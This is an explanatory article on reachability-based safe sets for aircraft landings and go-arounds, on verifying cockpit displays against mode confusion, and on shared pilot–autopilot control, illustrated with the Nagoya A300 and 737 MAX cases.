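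In 2013 Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues from NASA Ames and the German Aerospace Center addressed that last assumption for damaged aircraft, whose lift and drag are especially uncertain. In *Robust maneuvering envelope estimation based on reachability analysis*, they treated errors in the aerodynamic coefficients as the opponent in the game. They looked for states from which a 120,000 kg airliner could return to steady, controllable flight within two seconds, even if every coefficient was off by 10 or 20 per cent in the most harmful way. The safe region shrank noticeably as the assumed error grew.

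Lombaerts and colleagues checked the result by simulating a fuller version of the equations with many different control inputs. Some inputs brought the aircraft back from a starting point inside the computed set, but none of the inputs they tried did so from a starting point outside it. This supports their simplifications, although they tested only a sample of cases.

Bayen and colleagues expected an approach based on physical equations to make certification easier. Manufacturers now establish flight envelopes mainly through flight tests, according to *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (2026), by Mballo, Ferguson, Tomlin and colleagues. For aircraft with automatic envelope protection, certification also includes checks that the automation leaves the aircraft easy enough to fly. The paper presents reachability as a complement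 to this testing. Bayen and colleagues had argued that an airliner could run their method, citing the F-15 and T-33 flights. Those flights tested collision avoidance, so they are evidence that the computation can work in flight, but not that the landing model is accurate.

### Landing without engines

Tomlin's group has since used the DC9-30 data again to study landing after the engines fail. Without thrust the pilot cannot go around, so knowing whether a safe landing is still possible is essential. A strict speed margin can then do harm, because it rules out landings that would have succeeded with the aircraft outside the recommended speed range for a few seconds.

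*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (Mballo, Lee and Tomlin, 2025) sets absolute speed limits of 61 and 83 m/s and a recommended range of 66 to 78 m/s. The aircraft may leave the recommended range for a limited total time but must be back inside it at touchdown. The paper also adds a wind force of up to 10,000 N in either direction along the flight path, which can change the speed by about 0.17 m/s each second. This force does not represent gusts that alter the lift. From heights above roughly 22 m, a safe landing was possible only if the aircraft spent some time outside the recommended range.

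Counting seconds treats a small excursion like a large one. In their 2026 paper, Mballo and colleagues instead charge a cost that grows with the distance *d* outside the recommended range:

cost per second = 1 − exp(−K(λ) d/a).

Here *a* is a fixed scale set by the gap between the recommended and absolute limits, and *K* grows with a tuning parameter *λ*. An extra state variable tracks the remaining budget. When the budget runs out, the aircraft may no longer leave the recommended range. A larger *λ* makes small excursions use more of the budget. As *λ* grows without limit, every excursion uses 1 unit of the budget per second, and the method reduces to the 2025 method of counting seconds.

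Mballo and colleagues proved that the safe set shrinks without sudden jumps as *λ* rises, so a computer can find the most permissive acceptable value by repeatedly halving the range it searches. In their example, the recommended range was 66 to 79 m/s, the absolute limits were 61 and 84 m/s, and the budget was 5. They required the safe set to contain at most 35 per cent of the region between the recommended and absolute limits. The search gave *λ* = 3.66, which guaranteed a safe landing from some states as high as 33.46 m. For all three values of *λ* they show, every state at 30 m that allowed a safe landing was outside the recommended speed range.

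On a 3-degree path at 80 m/s, an aircraft at a height of 33 m is about eight seconds from touchdown, so the example covers only an engine failure at the end of a flight. The 35 per cent requirement measures how much of the region the safe set contains and doesn't measure the strain that any one landing puts on the aircraft. Mballo and colleagues list a measure based on the worst individual flight as future work, along with more detailed aircraft models. Their current model is a point mass with three aircraft variables, and its pilot controls only the angle of attack and cannot change the flaps.

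## Does the cockpit display tell the pilot enough to land or go around?

A safe set is of little use to pilots who cannot tell whether their aircraft is inside it. During an automatic landing, they rely on the display to know what the autopilot is doing and what it will do next. Being wrong about either is called *mode confusion*. Showing everything would overwhelm the pilot, so the display must leave some information out. In *Interface Verification*, Oishi (2002) asked how to guarantee mathematically that what it shows is enough.

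Pilots often have time to notice and correct their confusion, but in 1994 an Airbus A330 crashed on a test flight at Toulouse, killing all seven people on board. With an engine failure being simulated, the pilot was attempting a *go-around*, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away to try again. Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues (2008), in *Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems*, attribute the stall that followed to an unexpected combination of aircraft and engine behaviour, automatic envelope protection and confusing cockpit indications. A clearer display would have addressed only the last of these.

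### Comparing the machine with its display

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, a control theorist at the Technion in Israel, had developed a way to check displays. They draw the machine as a diagram of states joined by events, such as the press of a button, and draw the display as a second, simpler diagram. They then start both diagrams in their initial states and follow each event through both at once.

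Before the check begins, an engineer matches the events in the two diagrams by hand and sorts the states into classes, such as "unsafe". The check then looks for three faults:

- In an *error state*, the machine and the display have moved to states of different classes. The display might indicate a normal climb while the aircraft is about to stall.
- In a *blocking state*, the machine can respond to an event but the display's diagram has no matching response.
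- In an *augmented state*, the display indicates a change that the machine cannot make, such as a go-around after the aircraft has finished landing.

A diagram of modes and buttons shows that pressing the go-around switch starts a go-around, but it leaves out the physics. Whether the aircraft survives the manoeuvre depends on its speed, flight-path angle and height. In 2002, Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues added the physics in *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing* by computing safe sets first and then building the machine's diagram from them.

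### A safe landing without a safe go-around

The 2002 model describes a large airliner in the last moments of an automatic landing. The aircraft begins in the flare, with idle thrust and the flaps at their landing setting, Flaps-30. If nothing goes wrong, it touches down and rolls along the runway. If the pilot orders a go-around, the flaps move to Flaps-20 and the engines go to full thrust. Once the aircraft is climbing, the pilot raises the landing gear, and the autopilot can then reduce thrust. The aircraft levels off at a set altitude.

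| Mode | Flaps | Speed allowed (m/s) | Flight-path angle allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flare | 30 | 55.57 to 87.46 | −6° to 0° |
| Go-around, full thrust | 20 | 63.79 to 97.74 | −6° to 0° |
| Go-around, gear up | 20 | 63.79 to 97.74 | 0° to 13.3° |
| Altitude hold | 20 | 63.79 to 97.74 | −0.7° to 0.7° |

At touchdown, the sink rate must not exceed 1.829 m/s, and the nose must be between level and 12.9 degrees up so that the tail does not hit the runway.

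Oishi and colleagues computed one safe set for landing and another for going around. The two overlap only partly, in part because going around requires a higher minimum speed. An aircraft flaring at 60 m/s is fast enough to land. If it goes around, the model switches it immediately to Flaps-20, which has a minimum speed of 63.79 m/s, so the aircraft is outside its envelope. Designers cannot forbid all of these slow states, because an aircraft has to pass through some of them to land.

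Each safe set has an inside, a boundary and an outside, so two sets divide a mode into nine regions. These regions became the states of the machine's new diagram. Suppose the display shows only "flare" throughout the manoeuvre, and the pilot orders a go-around at 60 m/s. The display's diagram moves to an ordinary go-around, but the machine's diagram moves to an unsafe state. Under Degani and Heymann's rules, this mismatch is an error state. The pilot would find that the same switch, used under the same indication, sometimes works and sometimes doesn't.

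A later paper by Oishi, Hwang and Tomlin, *Immediate Observability of Discrete Event Systems with Application to User-Interface Design*, gives rules for when two modes may share an indication. A user who sees the current indication and knows the last event must always be able to tell which mode the machine is in. Two modes therefore need different indications if the same event can lead to either. The indication must also change whenever the machine changes mode without an event that the user can observe. During the flare, an aircraft can slow from 65 to 60 m/s without anyone touching a control, so under this second rule the display must change when a go-around stops being safe.

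### Splitting the system at human actions

The 2002 model assumed that the pilot followed the procedure exactly, changing the flaps and commanding the go-around at the same moment. Real pilots may change the flaps later or raise the gear earlier. In 2008, Oishi and colleagues published a general method that allows for such choices.

Nobody can guarantee what a pilot will do. If the computation treats every human action as a disturbance, it assumes that the pilot will choose the worst moment for each one. Matni and Oishi point out in *Reachability-based abstraction for an aircraft landing under shared control* that, for the go-around, this would lead to the advice never to land. Treating the actions as ordinary controls is too optimistic, because it assumes that the pilot always does the right thing.

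Oishi and colleagues settle for a weaker guarantee. They call a path *user-invariant* if it starts in the safe region and can leave only through a human action, not because of the automation or an outside event such as a fault. The display then has to show the person which actions would take the system out of that region.

Their first example is a driver approaching a traffic light that has just turned yellow. The light stays yellow for 4 seconds, and the junction is 10 m long. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then either brakes at 4 m/s² or accelerates at 2 m/s², without exceeding the speed limit of 24 m/s (86 km/h). The car must not be in the junction when the light is red.

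From a speed of *v*, the distance needed to stop is

1.5v + v²/8.

At 24 m/s this is 36 + 72 = 108 m. A driver already at the speed limit cannot accelerate, so the car covers 96 m before the light turns red. To clear the 10 m junction in that time, the car must be within 86 m of it when the light turns yellow. A driver between 86 and 108 m away can neither stop nor get through in time. No advice can help that driver, but a yellow light of about 4.9 seconds would ensure that every driver could do one or the other.

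At 15 m/s, by contrast, the driver can stop from 51 m or more and clear the junction from 56 m or less, so either choice works between 51 m and 56 m.

In this example, the method first splits the system wherever the driver acts, giving one part for braking, one for accelerating and one for the time before the driver has chosen. The driver makes no decisions within a part, so the usual computation can find each part's safe set.

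The second step turns these sets into discrete states. The safe sets for braking and accelerating divide all combinations of speed and distance into four regions, in which the driver can only brake, only accelerate, do either or do neither. Each region becomes one state in the diagram, and arrows show how the car can pass from one to another.

Finally, the method connects the parts by adding the driver's actions. Two actions in each of four regions give eight arrows, some leading to safe states and others to unsafe ones. The resulting diagram is a *discrete abstraction*, a finite model of the moving car that preserves the facts about safety. Oishi and colleagues prove that every path it allows from a safe state either stays safe or is user-invariant.

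This diagram still contains more detail than a driver needs. Standard simplification techniques merge states that lead to the same indications whatever happens next. A dashboard device would then need only five messages: continue driving, slow to stop, accelerate, accelerate or brake, and unsafe.

### The landing display

The pilot's possible actions split the aircraft model into five parts. After ordering a go-around, the pilot can change the flaps and raise the gear in either order, before or after the aircraft starts to climb. Raising the gear hardly affects the safe sets because it changes only the drag, and only slightly. Changing the flaps affects them much more.

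The complete diagram has 111 states. Oishi and colleagues reduced it to a small display that shows the actions expected or recommended in each mode and crosses out any actions that would make the aircraft unsafe.

The safe go-around region was also considerably larger than in 2002. The pilot can now command full thrust, leave the flaps at 30 while the aircraft gains speed, and then move them to 20. By the paper's figures for mass, thrust and drag, an aircraft in level flight takes only about 1.5 seconds to accelerate from 60 to 63.79 m/s. Much of the earlier restriction therefore came from assuming that the flaps changed immediately. In some states, the pilot can still land safely but cannot safely go around.

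That second and a half is optimistic because the model lets thrust jump from idle to maximum at once. Real jet engines take several seconds to build up thrust, and during that time the aircraft keeps sinking and may touch the runway. A more realistic engine model would therefore shrink the region again.

The model also leaves out wind, although the paper lists severe wind shear among the reasons for a go-around. The computation covers only the last 20 m of height and assumes that an aircraft climbing past 20 m within its limits can complete the rest of the go-around.

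The proof also assumes that the autopilot follows the control rule computed along with the safe sets. An existing autopilot that follows a different rule could fly the aircraft out of the safe set while the display still showed the aircraft as safe.

Oishi and colleagues report that they tested the approach in a commercial aircraft flight simulator and "successfully predicted problematic behaviors in human–automation interaction". They don't describe the behaviours or the test conditions, give the number of pilots, or compare pilots using the proposed display with pilots using an ordinary one. The test suggests that the method can find real problems, but it doesn't show how many it finds or whether the new display would prevent them.

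### When the pilot and the autopilot share the controls

In the go-around model, the pilot chooses modes and the autopilot flies the aircraft. In other situations, both act on the aircraft's pitch at once. Nikolai Matni, then a student at the University of British Columbia, and Oishi used the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya to study this problem.

The crew had accidentally triggered an automatic go-around during a manual approach. They pushed the nose down with the elevators to continue the descent, while the automation moved the whole horizontal stabiliser to bring the nose up. The aircraft could not follow the glide slope, so the crew abandoned the landing and pulled up. The elevators and the stabiliser were now both raising the nose, and the aircraft climbed too steeply and stalled.

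Matni and Oishi compute three safe sets for such a mode, each with a different assumption about the pilot. A state is "safe" if the aircraft stays within its limits even when the pilot works against the automation. It is "marginally safe" if the aircraft stays within its limits when the pilot does nothing, and "recoverably safe" if the aircraft can stay within them only with the pilot's help.

Matni and Oishi's more general 2009 paper, *Reachability analysis for continuous systems under shared control*, gives a simple example in which a moving object has to stay within 5 units of the origin. It starts at 4, moving outward at a speed of 3. The automation can brake at a rate of 3, which stops the object after 3²/(2 × 3) = 1.5 units, beyond the limit. If a person adds the same amount of braking, it stops after 0.75 units, within the limit. If the person instead pushes outward at a rate of 2,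 it travels 4.5 units before stopping. The starting state is therefore recoverably safe.

The 2009 paper also redefines "user-invariant" for continuous control. A set is user-invariant if the system remains inside it as long as the person's input stays within stated limits. For the marginally safe set, the limit is zero.

In the Nagoya model, the conflict between crew and automation leaves the stabiliser set for a climb of 10 degrees. When the crew returns to manual control, no state is "safe". The aircraft is marginally safe, so it stays within its limits if the crew leaves the elevators alone. A command to climb at a further 6.65 degrees takes it first into the recoverably safe region and then into a stall. According to Matni and Oishi, the crew knew that the aircraft was out of trim but did not know how much this limited what they could safely do. A display based on the three sets would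 have shown that limit.

The model reproduces the accident only in outline. It combines the A300's modes with simplified DC-8 equations that are accurate only for small changes around steady flight, and a stall is a large change. Matni and Oishi also built the model with the accident in mind, so the match does not show that their method would have predicted it. Their "safe" label also rests on the assumption that a pilot working against the automation uses at most a quarter of the available control range.

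### Pilots who miss what the display shows

All of these checks assume that the pilot notices and understands everything on the display, as Oishi and colleagues acknowledge. That is a large assumption about someone who may have only seconds to decide whether to land, and the method cannot distinguish a clear warning from one in tiny letters in a corner. Matni and Oishi respond that how the display shows information is vitally important, but that they consider only what it shows because they can quantify that.

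If a display lacks information that even a perfectly attentive pilot would need, better lettering or more careful reading will not fix it. The original Boeing 737 MAX had a fault of this kind. Pulling back on the control column normally stopped the electric motor from trimming the nose down, but not when the command came from MCAS, an automatic system found only on the MAX. The cockpit did not show which system was commanding the motor, so pilots could not predict from the display what pulling back would do. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after their crews failed to overcome MCAS.

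A display that passes the check may still fail in use, since a pilot can misread or overlook an indication. A failed check doesn't always mean the pilot lacks the necessary information, because a diagram of mode indications leaves out the airspeed indicator, the view of the runway and the pilot's training. These would help only partly with the go-around, because its safety depends on speed, flight-path angle and height together, and no single instrument shows which combinations are safe.

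Other researchers have included human mistakes in the model. Bolton, Zheng and Kang, in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, note that engineers can already use proofs to determine whether a human error could ever cause a problem. Their method adds the probability of such errors, so engineers can distinguish a display that fails after a common slip from one that fails only after a very unlikely series of mistakes. However, the result depends on estimates of how often people make errors.

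Displays have remained a problem in service. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) uses aviation examples in which the interface failed to convey the automation's state or behaviour to the crew. It argues that the main task of human factors, the study of how people work with machines, should be to specify how the interface conveys this information, even when the automation works as designed.
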